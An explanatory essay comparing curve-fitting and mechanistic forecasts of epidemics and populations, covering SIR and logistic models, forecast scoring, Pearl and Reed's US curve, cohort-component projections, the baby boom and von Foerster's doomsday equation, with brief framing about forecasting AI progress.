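# Curve-fitting and mechanistic forecasts of epidemics and populations, and what their record says about forecasting AI

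## The two kinds of forecast and how they are scored

Epidemiologists forecast how many people will fall ill and demographers forecast population size, and both use two kinds of forecast. A curve-fitting forecast, also called an extrapolation, extends a mathematical curve or statistical pattern fitted to past values, without modelling the process behind them. A mechanistic forecast comes from simulating that process (infection for epidemics, and birth, ageing, death and migration for populations). Demographers have checked both kinds against later censuses since the 1950s, and the COVID-19 pandemic added hundreds of thousands of scored forecasts. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) can likewise extend a trend in measured capability or model the research that produces it.

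The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, written for economists, distinguishes the two kinds of model by whether the numbers estimated from the data mean something in an explicit account of how the disease spreads. If they do, it calls the model "structural", its word for mechanistic. A doctor can check a recovery rate against patients, but the steepness of a fitted curve can be checked only against more of the same data.

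### One outbreak, three equations

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 100 are infectious. While almost everyone else is still susceptible, each infectious person infects others at a rate of 0.5 a day and recovers at a rate of 0.25 a day, so the average infectious period is four days. Each infectious person therefore infects two others on average (0.5 divided by 0.25), and this average is called the reproduction number. The number of infectious people grows at a rate of 0.25 a day (0.5 minus 0.25), which doubles it every 2.8 days.

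A forecaster who has seen only the first counts, and has no theory of infection, can fit an exponential:

I(t) = I(0) × e^(rt)

Here I(t) is the number infectious on day t, I(0) the number at the start, r the growth rate per day and e the constant 2.718. In a city of one million people, with 100 infectious at the start and r at 0.25, the curve exceeds the city's population on about day 37 and predicts more than two million infectious three days later.

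The usual repair is a curve that levels off. The logistic equation is

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

where C is the count, dC/dt its change per day, r the growth rate while the count is small, and K the ceiling, which population biologists call the carrying capacity. The bracket is close to 1 when C is far below K, so growth is then nearly exponential, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* points out. It shrinks to zero as C nears K. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

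C(t) = C(0)K / [C(0) + (K − C(0)) × e^(−rt)]

The third option is mechanistic. A compartmental model moves people between states, and the simplest has three: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered or otherwise removed (R), each measured as a share of the population. W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published it in 1927, and it goes by the name of SIR:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

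The infection rate is β (0.5 in the example) and the recovery rate is γ (0.25). S and I are multiplied because each new infection requires one susceptible and one infectious person, so infections slow when either group is small. The reproduction number at the start, R₀, equals β/γ and is distinct from the compartment R. A common extension, SEIR, adds an "exposed" state for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on.

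At the start S is almost 1, so the second equation reduces to exponential growth at rate β − γ, which House and Keeling (2010) write as γ(R₀ − 1) in *Epidemic prediction and control in clustered populations*. The infectious share peaks when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀, which is one half in the example. The infectious share at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, and the share z ever infected solves 1 − z = e^(−R₀z). For R₀ = 2, Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, tabulates 15% of the population infectious at the peak and 80% infected by the end.

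Run side by side, the exponential and the SIR model give these numbers of infectious people:

| Day | Exponential | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 14,800 | 14,000 |
| 30 | 181,000 | 101,000 |
| 36 | 810,000 | 153,000 (peak) |

After twenty days the two differ by 6%, which ordinary reporting noise would hide. Sixteen days later they differ by a factor of five.

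### What early data leave open

Unlike the exponential, the logistic curve does not grow without limit, but the forecaster has to supply its ceiling, and early counts give little information about it. For example, two logistic curves can both start at 100 with a growth rate of 0.25 a day but have ceilings of 100,000 and one million. On day 10 they stand at 1,205 and 1,217, only 1% apart, though one will end up ten times as high as the other.

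Outbreak forecasters have had trouble estimating an epidemic's final size early on. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to cases in Sierra Leone and Guinea, and the estimated final size kept rising as new data came in. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that the estimate settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, when growth begins to slow. The forecast is much less useful by then.

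Early data also leave the peak of an SIR model uncertain, because the peak depends on the ratio of the infection rate β to the recovery rate γ, and early growth reveals only their difference. Rates of 0.5 and 0.25 give growth of 0.25 a day, and so do rates of 0.35 and 0.10. The early curves look the same, but the first pair gives a reproduction number of 2 and a peak with 15% of the city infectious, while the second gives 3.5 and 36%. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an epidemic with a true reproduction number of 3, added noise to the daily counts, and estimated β and γ, repeating this a thousand times. The estimated difference β − γ hardly changed, but the implied reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease. The noise level was chosen for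 illustration, so the exact range matters less than the pattern, which the paper also derives mathematically.

Making a mechanistic model more realistic can make its parameters harder to estimate. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* adds two unknowns to the SIR model, the share of people already immune and the share of infections that are reported. Different combinations of these and the infection rate then produce the same early growth and the same reported total. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a clinical estimate of the infectious period or an antibody survey. A mechanistic model has parameters that such information can inform, which a fitted curve generally lacks.

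The SIR ceiling also depends on an assumption about how people mix. The formula for final size is fairly robust to biology, and *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) notes that it still holds when infection has a latent period and when infectious periods vary from person to person. It is much less robust to who meets whom. House and Keeling found that, for the same early growth rate, a population whose contacts form tight clusters has a larger epidemic and a higher peak than the simple formula implies. The formula also fails if contacts change during the epidemic. If people in the example city cut their contacts by 40% on day 20, every count up to that day is the same as it would be without the cut, but the epidemic ends with about 35% infected instead of 80%.

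This kind of behavioural feedback, in which people or governments change what they do in response to the quantity being forecast, clearly occurred in 2020. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted an SEIR-type model to deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July of that year. One version held contacts constant, and three others let transmission fall as deaths rose. The versions with feedback fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant version gave a lower reproduction number in all 20, yet a larger final epidemic. They also prove that, within the class of models they consider, the constant version overstates the epidemic's final size for any given reproduction number. The study compares fits to past deaths, in places chosen because their first wave had clearly risen and fallen, so it explains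 a bias but does not measure forecasting skill.

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) added a compartment for people in lockdown to the SIR model and fitted the model to active cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020. The fit was good, but the lockdown stopped the epidemic under only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data and merely slowed its growth under the other 74%. The paper then repeated the fit on error-free data generated by its own model, in a run where the lockdown fails, and still found a 3% chance of success. That result is much closer to certainty than the one from the real data, so noise and incomplete records clearly matter too. But the range of compatible paths still widened quickly beyond the last data point. The paper concludes that forecasters should give probabilities instead of a single date for the peak, which seems right.

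### A difference of degree

Both kinds of forecast can use the same logistic curve. A demographer who fits it to census totals is extrapolating. An epidemiologist can instead derive it from a mechanism, contact between the infected and the susceptible, because, as Faris shows, the infected share in the SIR model follows a logistic curve exactly when the recovery rate is zero.

Mechanistic models also tend to rely on extrapolated inputs. An SIR forecast for next month needs next month's infection rate, and the simplest choice is to carry forward the latest estimate. Population forecasters do much the same with the cohort-component method, which ages each birth group forward and accounts for births, deaths and migration separately. Smith (1997), in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models*, says the future rates can come from their most recent values, time-series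 analysis of past rates, or a theory that predicts them. The first two are still extrapolations from past rates.

Smith classifies population models by complexity and by whether they are causal, following a scheme he published with Terry Sincich in 1992. A model's complexity depends on its mathematics, number of variables and level of detail. Causal models use outside variables such as employment to drive the forecast, while non-causal models forecast demographic quantities only from their own history.

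| | Non-causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Linear or exponential extrapolation | A fixed number of new residents for each new job (an invented example) |
| Complex | Cohort-component method; ARIMA, a statistical method that predicts from past values and past errors | Models that tie migration to a regional economy |

The cohort-component method is hard to classify. It simulates ageing and death, so it is mechanistic, but Smith classes it as non-causal because its birth rates don't depend on anything outside demography. Comparing simple and complex methods is therefore close to comparing curve-fitting and mechanism, but not identical, since ARIMA is complex and has no mechanism. Smith also accepts Andrei Rogers's point that simple and complex are ends of a continuum, and he prefers to speak of "simpler" and "more complex" models.

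Epidemic models can also fall between the two kinds. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Modeling the Spread of COVID-19 Is So Damn Hard* describes a model by Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist, who combined a compartmental model with machine learning. Its only data were daily deaths, and a computer search chose the reproduction number, fatality rate and other settings that best matched them. The model's structure is mechanistic, but the way it uses data is close to curve-fitting.

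Still, models at the two ends of the range have different weaknesses. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, point out that a mechanistic model can start with very little data and can produce a course of events that no past record contains, whereas a statistical model mostly repeats patterns from past data. But a mechanistic model depends on its assumptions, and a very detailed one may suffer more than a flexible curve when they are wrong. Reported cases also reflect holidays, clinic visits and late paperwork, which a statistical model can fit without explaining but an equation for infection leaves out. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) therefore treats comparing the two kinds as a way to measure how much knowledge of the disease adds.

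The two kinds of forecast also differ in how a forecaster can respond to an error. In the Cleveland Fed's account, a curve-fitter who used a curve with one peak for an epidemic that had two can switch to a curve with two peaks. A mechanistic modeller has to work out which assumption failed, which is harder but may teach the modeller something.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Lauer and colleagues define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on data already observed. The forecast horizon is how far the forecast reaches beyond the last data point. Demographers often distinguish a forecast from a projection. Smith defines a projection as the numerical result of a set of techniques and assumptions, and a forecast as the projection the analyst thinks most likely to come true. In practice the distinction tends to disappear, and Smith treats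 projections as forecasts when he compares their accuracy.

A scenario projection states what would follow if certain assumptions held, such as "With contacts unchanged, 80% of the city will catch the disease." If people then stay at home and 35% catch it, the projection may still have been correct. Its error against the outcome reflects both the quality of the model and the difference between the assumed behaviour and the real one. Publishing the projection may even have caused that difference. Lauer and colleagues describe how a forecast of a large outbreak prompts officials to act, the outbreak stays small, and the forecast looks wrong even though it served the public well. They recommend issuing several forecasts under different interventions, which is sensible, but an evaluator must still decide which scenario came closest to what people did.

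### Scores and baselines

Population studies mostly use percentage errors. Suppose a forecast is 10% too high for one town, 5% too low for a second and 30% too high for a third. The mean absolute percentage error, which ignores the signs, is 15%, and the median absolute percentage error is 10%. Authors abbreviate both to MAPE, although a few badly missed towns can make the mean much larger than the median. The bias is the average error with the signs kept, here about 12% too high. A method can have large errors and almost no bias if its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

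Epidemic forecasts now usually come as ranges, and a range needs a different score. It should be narrow, and it should contain the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard in the field. For a single range from l to u, meant to contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

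(u − l), plus (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below the range, or plus (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above it.

An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range costs ten. The weighted interval score combines K such ranges with the median forecast m:

[½|y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Lower is better. Three forecasters who all give 100 cases as their central value, two of them with an 80% range around it, would score as follows:

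| Forecast | 102 cases occur | 110 cases occur | 150 cases occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, range 80 to 120 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 39.3 |
| 100, range 95 to 105 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |
| 100, no range | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

When a forecast is a single number, the weighted interval score equals the absolute error, which makes it easy to read. It is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. However, it can favour a forecast centred nearer the outcome over one that gave the exact outcome more probability. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one centred on 60 cases with a wide spread and the other on 80 with a narrower one. The second gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was nearer. The first does better on the older logarithmic score, which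 depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. Because the weighted interval score is in units of cases or deaths, large places and bad weeks dominate a plain average.

A separate check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. If a forecaster issues 100 ranges at the 80% level and only 60 contain the outcome, the ranges are too narrow.

These numbers mean little on their own. An average error of 20 cases may be excellent in a fast-moving epidemic and poor in a quiet month. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a naive baseline, a minimal forecast that a useful model has to beat, such as "next week equals this week". Suppose weekly cases are 100, 120, 150 and 140. The naive forecasts for the last three weeks are 100, 120 and 150, and their errors of 20, 30 and 10 add up to 60. A model that predicted 125, 140 and 155 has errors of 5, 10 and 15, which add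 up to 30. Its relative error is 30/60, or 0.5. A ratio above 1 would mean that the model did worse than the baseline. Evaluators form the same ratio with weighted interval scores. The baseline is worth checking each time because the ratio depends on it. *EpiFlow*, for example, uses an ARIMA model instead of repeating last week's number.

The comparison also has to use data that was not used to build the model. Lauer and colleagues give an example from dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. The version that best fitted the data it was built on had 14 explanatory variables. When they left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others, the best version had five. They then tested that version and a single-variable version on five later years, 2010 to 2014. The single-variable version did better, with about 20% less error than a baseline that used each province's median over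 the previous ten years.

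## Population forecasts from Verhulst to the baby boom

A population forecast can be clearly tested against the next census. The demographer Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, contrasts this with the predictions of Karl Marx and Max Weber, where scholars cannot easily agree on what either man forecast or what then happened. The United States has held a census every ten years since 1790, so it became a natural place to test both the logistic curve and the cohort-component method.

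### A law of growth

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, which Deakin (2024) converts to growth of 2.8% a year. Malthus thought food production could at best rise by a fixed amount every 25 years. If 7 million people start with just enough to eat, a century of doubling gives 112 million people and food for 35 million. The statistician Udny Yule objected in a 1925 address that this argument proves only that a confined population cannot keep doubling, and doesn't describe how the population does grow (quoted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

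Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published an equation for limited population growth in 1838. He started from exponential growth, dp/dt = mp, where p is the population and m a constant, and subtracted a term for the obstacles to growth. He did not know what that term should be, so he chose the simplest one, np², which gives the logistic equation with a ceiling of m/n. He had earlier abandoned the work because he could not test it with the population figures of the time, and he published it only when a colleague, Adolphe Quetelet, invited him to.

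In a longer 1845 paper, Verhulst named the curve "logistic" and conceded that one could make infinitely many assumptions about how growth slows. He used the United States as his example of growth without obstacles, because its population had multiplied by about 2.1 every 25 years between 1790 and 1840. At that rate, it would have reached about 330 million in 1940, but that year's census counted 132 million.

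Verhulst's estimate of the ceiling on Belgium's population depended heavily on the equation he chose. He put the population at 3.63 million in 1815, 4.25 million in 1830 and 4.80 million in 1845, and the logistic curve through those points has a ceiling of 6.6 million. In 1847 he tried a different equation, in which the number of people added each year falls steadily as the population nears its ceiling. With the same three figures, it gave a ceiling of 9.4 million. Belgium passed 6.6 million around 1900 and now has almost 12 million people.

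### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

Scholars had forgotten Verhulst's work by the time Pearl and Reed (1920), at Johns Hopkins University, independently arrived at the same equation in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*. They started from the practical need to estimate the population between censuses, which anyone calculating a birth or death rate must do. A smooth curve through the census counts supplies these estimates, but Pearl and Reed warned that such a curve need not reveal any law of growth.

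They went on to look for a law anyway. They hypothesized that a population grows in proportion to its present size and to its territory's unused capacity to support people. In a thinly settled country, they argued, people have children freely and encourage friends abroad to join them, and both tendencies weaken as the land fills up. Although they offered a causal explanation for the curve, their forecast was still curve-fitting, because the model contained no births, deaths or migrants and its three constants came entirely from census totals.

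For the United States, with y in millions and t in years since 1780, the curve was

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313t))

Pearl and Reed's curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and close to the ten in between. Its ceiling is 197.27 million. Growth begins to slow at half the ceiling, 98.6 million, which the curve reaches in 1914, four years after the last census they used. They were therefore estimating the ceiling from data that ended before growth began to slow, as forecasters of Ebola and Zika did a century later. The curve takes nearly 300 years to climb from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, and their data covered 120 of them.

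The equation determined the upper half of the curve. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its slowdown mirrors its take-off. Yule called this a limitation and said that only experience could show how symmetrical real population growth would be.

The forecasts were close at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) reported in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* that the forecast for 1920 had been 1.6% too high, the one for 1930 0.3% too low and the one for 1940 3.7% too high. Because the last error was larger, they also fitted a new curve to all sixteen censuses from 1790 to 1940, which gave a lower ceiling of 184 million. The table compares both curves with the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. The last column is a naive baseline that adds 16 million people each decade, the country's gain between 1900 and 1910.

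| Census | Count (millions) | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Straight line from 1900 and 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | | 107.9 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | | 123.9 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | | 139.9 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 155.9 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 171.9 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 187.8 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 203.8 |
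| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 235.8 |

(The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which had fewer than two million people between them even in 2000.)

The population passed 184 million in about 1961 and 197 million in about 1967, with no sign of levelling off. The 1920 curve gave 165 million for 1967 and is still below 197 million in 2100.

The new curve fitted the past better, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million for the old one, but it was further from every later census. The 1940 count came after a decade of few births and little immigration, and refitting the curve to include it lowered the ceiling permanently, even though the slump was temporary. Pearl and his colleagues declined to say which curve would do better in 1950. They hoped to return to the question then, but Pearl died five days before the paper appeared. The Texas A&M paper fitted a logistic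 model to the counts up to 2000 and got a ceiling of 443 million.

For the first forty years, the 1920 curve was closer to the census than the straight line. From 1960 on, the straight line was closer, although it was also too low. One country's history can't settle which method is better in general, but it shows that a method can match four censuses well and then do poorly on the fifth.

Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, including economic and social conditions. If these changed, a new curve was needed. Fitting a new curve is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but allowing for it makes the supposed law very hard to refute, since almost any miss can count as evidence that conditions changed.

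### Counting people by age

The English economist Edwin Cannan used a different method in 1895. He compared successive censuses of England and Wales to find what share of each age group lived to the next census, and applied those shares to the people alive in 1891. He assumed that the number of births each year would stay constant. From this he argued that population growth might well stop within the next century. The American demographer P. K. Whelpton published a projection by age for the United States in 1928. *Cohort-component population projections*, a teaching text from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, credits him with developing the procedure that demographers use today.

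The procedure extends a simple identity:

P(t + n) = P(t) + B − D + I − E

The population n years from now equals today's population plus births (B) and immigrants (I), minus deaths (D) and emigrants (E). This is true by definition, because people can join or leave a population in no other way. The cohort-component method applies the identity to each age group separately. In a projection with five-year steps, the demographer

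1. starts with the number of women and men in each five-year age group;
2. multiplies each group by the share expected to survive five more years, and moves the survivors up one group, so that children aged 0–4 become children aged 5–9;
3. adds the expected immigrants at each age and subtracts the emigrants;
4. takes the average number of women in each childbearing age group during the step, multiplies it by the birth rate for that age, and adds up the births;
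5. divides the births into girls and boys, removes those expected to die before the step ends, and enters the rest as the new group aged 0–4.

The result is the starting population for the next step. Wilson and Rees (2021), in *A brief guide to producing a national population projection*, describe the algebra as fairly simple but say that preparing a projection as a whole takes careful judgement. Much of that judgement is about future rates of birth, death and migration.

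A toy population shows what the method adds to a forecast from totals alone. It consists only of women, with 150 aged 0–19, 100 aged 20–39 and 60 aged 40–59. Each woman has one daughter, and nobody dies before 60, when women leave the count. Each step lasts 20 years, and the number of births in a step is the average of the 20–39 group's sizes at the start and end of the step. In the first step that group grows from 100 to 150, so there are 125 births.

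| Year | Aged 0–19 | Aged 20–39 | Aged 40–59 | Total | Total if the first step's growth rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 60 | 310 | 310 |
| 20 | 125 | 150 | 100 | 375 | 375 |
| 40 | 137.5 | 125 | 150 | 412.5 | 454 |
| 60 | 131 | 137.5 | 125 | 394 | 549 |
| Long run | 133 | 133 | 133 | 400 | no limit |

Fertility is at replacement level throughout, since each woman leaves one daughter, yet the population ends up 29% larger than it began because of its age structure. At the start there are many girls and few older women, and as the girls grow up they fill the older groups and have daughters. Demographers call this population momentum, a term Keyfitz made standard in the 1970s. Likewise, a country with few young people can keep shrinking for decades after its fertility returns to replacement.

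A forecaster who has only the totals can't tell whether the rise from 310 to 375 comes from large families or from a bulge of young people. An exponential curve continues the rise indefinitely. A logistic curve through the first three totals does better, but it levels off at 447 and gives 431 for year 60, so it misses the fall to 394.

### The 1930s projections and the baby boom

Birth rates fell across the industrial world in the 1920s and early 1930s. At 1933 rates, a woman in England and Wales would have had about 1.7 children over her life, too few to replace the parents' generation. The cohort-component method was well suited to projecting the effect of these low birth rates, because the total population was still growing slightly and showed little sign of decline.

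Enid Charles published the best-known British projections in 1935. She calculated that the population of England and Wales would fall from about 40 million to about 20 million by 2035 if birth and death rates stayed at their 1933 levels, and to 4.4 million if both kept falling as they had been. The 2021 census counted 59.6 million. In the United States, Whelpton and Warren Thompson prepared projections that the government's National Resources Committee published in 1938. Their medium projections put the 1980 population between 150 and 160 million, with growth nearly over. The 1980 census counted 226.5 million.

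American fertility rose from a little over two children per woman at 1936 rates to almost four at 1957 rates. Annual births rose from 2.3 million in 1933 to 4.3 million in 1957. Official forecasters were slow to accept that the change would last. Robert Wyman, drawing on examples collected by the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, reports that the actual population exceeded the highest of the US Census Bureau's 1947 forecasts within three years.

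The toy population shows how one wrong birth rate can cause such an error and make it permanent, even when the accounting is right. Suppose that women have 1.5 daughters each during the second step, and one each before and after it. The total in year 40 is then 481 instead of the projected 412.5. All the extra people are under 20. The projection is still right about the 275 women aged 20 and over, because they were already alive when it was made. Twenty years later the extra girls are having daughters, and the total is 497 instead of 394, although fertility has returned to the assumed level.

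Demographers could have foreseen part of the boom by making better use of their data. The birth rate for a single year depends on both how many children women have and when they have them. Couples who put off a child during the Depression lowered the rates of the 1930s and raised those of the 1940s, so the 1930s rates understated how many children these couples would eventually have. Whelpton later responded by tracking births to each generation of women across their lives. But postponement explains only part of the boom. American women born around 1908 had about 2.3 children on average, and those born in the early 1930s had about 3.2. The younger group were still small children when Thompson and Whelpton's projections came out in 1938, and the age tables could not have shown how many children they would want.

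The 1930s projections thus simulated ageing and survival but extrapolated fertility. Charles's figure of 4.4 million came from extending a trend in birth rates for a century, while carefully accounting for age. The Census Bureau raised its projections after the boom and made the opposite mistake, forecasting too many people. According to Wyman, the 1975 population was below the lowest forecast from four years earlier.

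For 1980, the 1938 medium projections were 29% to 34% too low, Pearl and Reed's 1920 curve was 23% too low, even though its data ended in 1910, and the straight line was 10% too low. Knowing everyone's age did little to offset a large error in fertility. It should help more over a decade or two, when most of the people concerned are already alive. These results don't make the logistic curve the better method, since it failed for the same reason as the 1938 projections and was further off than the straight line.

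### The doomsday equation

While the United States had its baby boom, the population of the world was growing faster than ever. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a curve for it that had no ceiling. Their reasoning was the reverse of Pearl and Reed's. Animals in a crowded space compete, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population may be better at overcoming the obstacles to growth. In that case growth per person rises with the population N:

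dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a and k are constants. When k is close to 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. The resulting curve is a hyperbola. It doubles in about half the time that remains before a fixed date, when it becomes infinite, whereas an exponential curve has a constant doubling time and is finite at every date.

The three fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population covering roughly two thousand years and obtained

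N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within 7% of it. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, which the authors called doomsday. It would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* takes this as a sign that he was joking about the exact day. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not expect an infinite population and meant the equation as a warning. The paper called for deliberately halving the birth rate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science*, which had published the paper, and called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The authors defended their mathematics.

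The hyperbola had an advantage over the logistic as a description of the past. The world's growth rate had been rising for centuries, and Yule had pointed out in 1925 that a population whose growth rate is steadily rising cannot be following a simple logistic curve, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic population falls from the start.

The formula gives these values, set beside the United Nations estimates in *World Population Prospects* (2024):

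| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the doomsday equation implied. The mathematician James Serrin revisited the forecast in *Science* in 1975, in "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the equation had stayed on track through 1973. By today's estimates, the population that year was about 3.9 billion, while the formula gave 3.5 billion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population stayed above the formula's values until the halfway point in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, while SciTechDaily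 dates the change to about 1993.

SciTechDaily also says that the equation outperformed most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. That may be true of many forecasts from the period, but the most prominent one, the United Nations' medium projection of 1958, was closer than the equation for both 1975 and 2000. It put the population at about 3.8 billion in 1975 and 6.3 billion in 2000, while the equation gives 3.6 and 6.9 billion. The estimates for those years are now 4.1 and 6.2 billion.

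The trend that the curve extended began to break almost as soon as the paper appeared. Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), dates the peak in the world's growth rate to the early 1960s. The rate reached a little over 2% a year and has since fallen to about 1%. The formula implied growth of 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Because the formula's rate started below the real one, the population took more than thirty years to fall behind the curve, and until then anyone who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong.

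The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, interviewed by Tiroler Tageszeitung, attributes the break to changes in births and deaths. Growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children died, but once child mortality is low it can't fall much further. Meanwhile, people in most of the world came to want about two children. Ediev still thinks the hyperbola may have captured something real, since larger populations produce more knowledge, which improves survival and allows more growth. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall says that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he treated a passing phase as a universal law. Birchenall applies the warning to AI too, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

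Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. The margin measured how tightly the 24 estimates determined the curve, and did not include the chance that the population would stop following it.

Applying the balancing equation could have exposed the problem in 1960. The world has no migration in or out, so its population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, and the highest national birth rates on record are about 5 or 6 births a year for every 100 people. From about 2009, the hyperbola grows faster than that, which would be impossible even if nobody died. Counting births and deaths would therefore have ruled out the last seventeen years of the curve, though it would not have predicted when fertility would fall, just as it did not help Whelpton predict the baby boom.

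## Simple and complex population methods compared, 1954 to 2008

Each census provides only one test of a forecast for a single country, but dozens or thousands of tests across states, counties and world regions. From the 1950s, demographers therefore compared several methods across many places, usually with the same launch year (the last year of data used in a forecast) and the same target year.

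In 1954, White ran an early test of simple and complex methods on American states. According to Smith's 1997 review of the field, she compared projections that carry each age group forward with four simple extrapolations, using target years of 1940 and 1950 and horizons of ten and twenty years. The simple methods had larger errors in some comparisons and smaller errors in others. The differences were mostly small, and White concluded that no method was clearly superior.

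Leach's 1981 study of Great Britain, which Smith also summarizes, favoured curve-fitting more strongly. Leach checked logistic curves and component projections against censuses between 1931 and 1971, and judged the logistic curve more reliable for total population. But the same curve had failed badly in the United States, and Leach used a fairly small number of observations from one country.

Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, covered 24 regions of the world. He measured error as the difference between the forecast and actual growth rates, to compare short forecasts with long ones and small regions with large ones. If a demographer forecasts growth of 1.5% a year and the population grows by 1.2%, the error is 0.3 percentage points, which adds up to about 3% of the population after ten years. The United Nations' cohort-component projections had typical errors of about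 0.3 percentage points in developed regions and 0.5 in developing ones, where the projections were usually too low. Stoto also tested simple forecasts, which assumed that each region would grow over the next five or ten years at the same rate as over the last five or ten. He found that these forecasts were almost unbiased and that their errors were as small as or smaller than those of the more complex methods.

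The comparison is probably biased towards the simple method. Stoto included UN projections that started in 1950 and badly underestimated growth in developing regions, but his earliest simple extrapolation could start only in 1955 because his population figures began in 1950. He also warned that the simple method had not been adequately tested beyond ten years.

### Eight methods for the American states

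*Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states* (Smith and Sincich, 1992) tested eight methods from five launch years, roughly 1955, 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980. The first four methods in the table used only two population figures, ten years apart. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over the launch years.

| Method | Assumption | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
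|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The state gains as many people each year as in the past decade | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Exponential | The state grows by the same percentage each year as in the past decade | 3.9 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Share of growth | The state keeps its share of national growth | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Shift-share | The state's share of the national population keeps changing at the same pace | 3.8 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
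| ARIMA | Yearly changes follow their pattern since 1900 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Census Bureau (cohort-component) | Births, deaths and migration follow chosen rates | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| National Planning Association | Migration follows forecast employment | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.4 | |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Migration follows forecast employment | 4.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 |

At ten years, the average errors of the best and worst methods differed by one percentage point. For a state of five million people, that is an error of 300,000 versus 350,000. At twenty years, linear extrapolation had the smallest error and exponential extrapolation clearly the largest. The exponential forecasts were 7.8% too high on average, while the ARIMA forecasts were 6.0% too low.

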